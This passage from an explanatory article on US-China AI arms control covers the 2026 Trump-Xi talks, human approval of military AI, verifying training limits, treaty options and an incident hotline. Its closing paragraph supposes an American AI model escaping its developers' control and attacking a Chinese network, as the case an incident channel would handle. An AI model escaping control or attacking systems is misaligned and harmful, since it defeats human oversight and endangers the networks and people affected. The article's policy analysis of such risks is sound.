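All of these checks would be easier to keep if the rivalry eased. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. After an earlier summit in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents.

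A firm rule on human involvement could protect people at home as well as abroad, because a soldier who has to approve an attack can refuse. But a state might satisfy the rule with one loyal officer who approves the actions of a thousand drones. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, since a software update could remove the approval step without changing anything an inspector could see on the weapon.

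Limits on training would be easier to check because large data centres need many chips and a lot of electricity. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to develop better ways to check, including chips with built-in controls. Inspectors also need enough time to find a secret project. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month. If the project needs 24 months to gain a dangerous lead, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of staying hidden that long. If automated research cuts the time to six months, the chance rises to 26 percent. On these invented figures, an agreement would be much easier to enforce before AI greatly speeds up its own development.

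Critics are right that an agreement nobody can verify might make things worse. A side that kept its word would fall behind one that cheated, and suspicion of cheating would give both governments a new reason for secrecy. Verification would also require some new executive powers, such as authority to inspect private data centres and keep a register of advanced chips. But Congress could define those powers narrowly, and they would not require the government to merge or run the labs.

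The legal form of an agreement would affect how long it lasted. Koh writes that recent presidents have almost given up asking the Senate to approve treaties. A president can make a deal faster alone, but a successor can leave it just as fast, as Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. Chinese leaders who expected a successor to leave would have less reason to slow down. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting, which are hard to get, but it would give Congress a say in the terms.

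The incident channel needs less trust than a limit on training. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese network, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Chinese engineers could check the warning against what they saw on their own systems.
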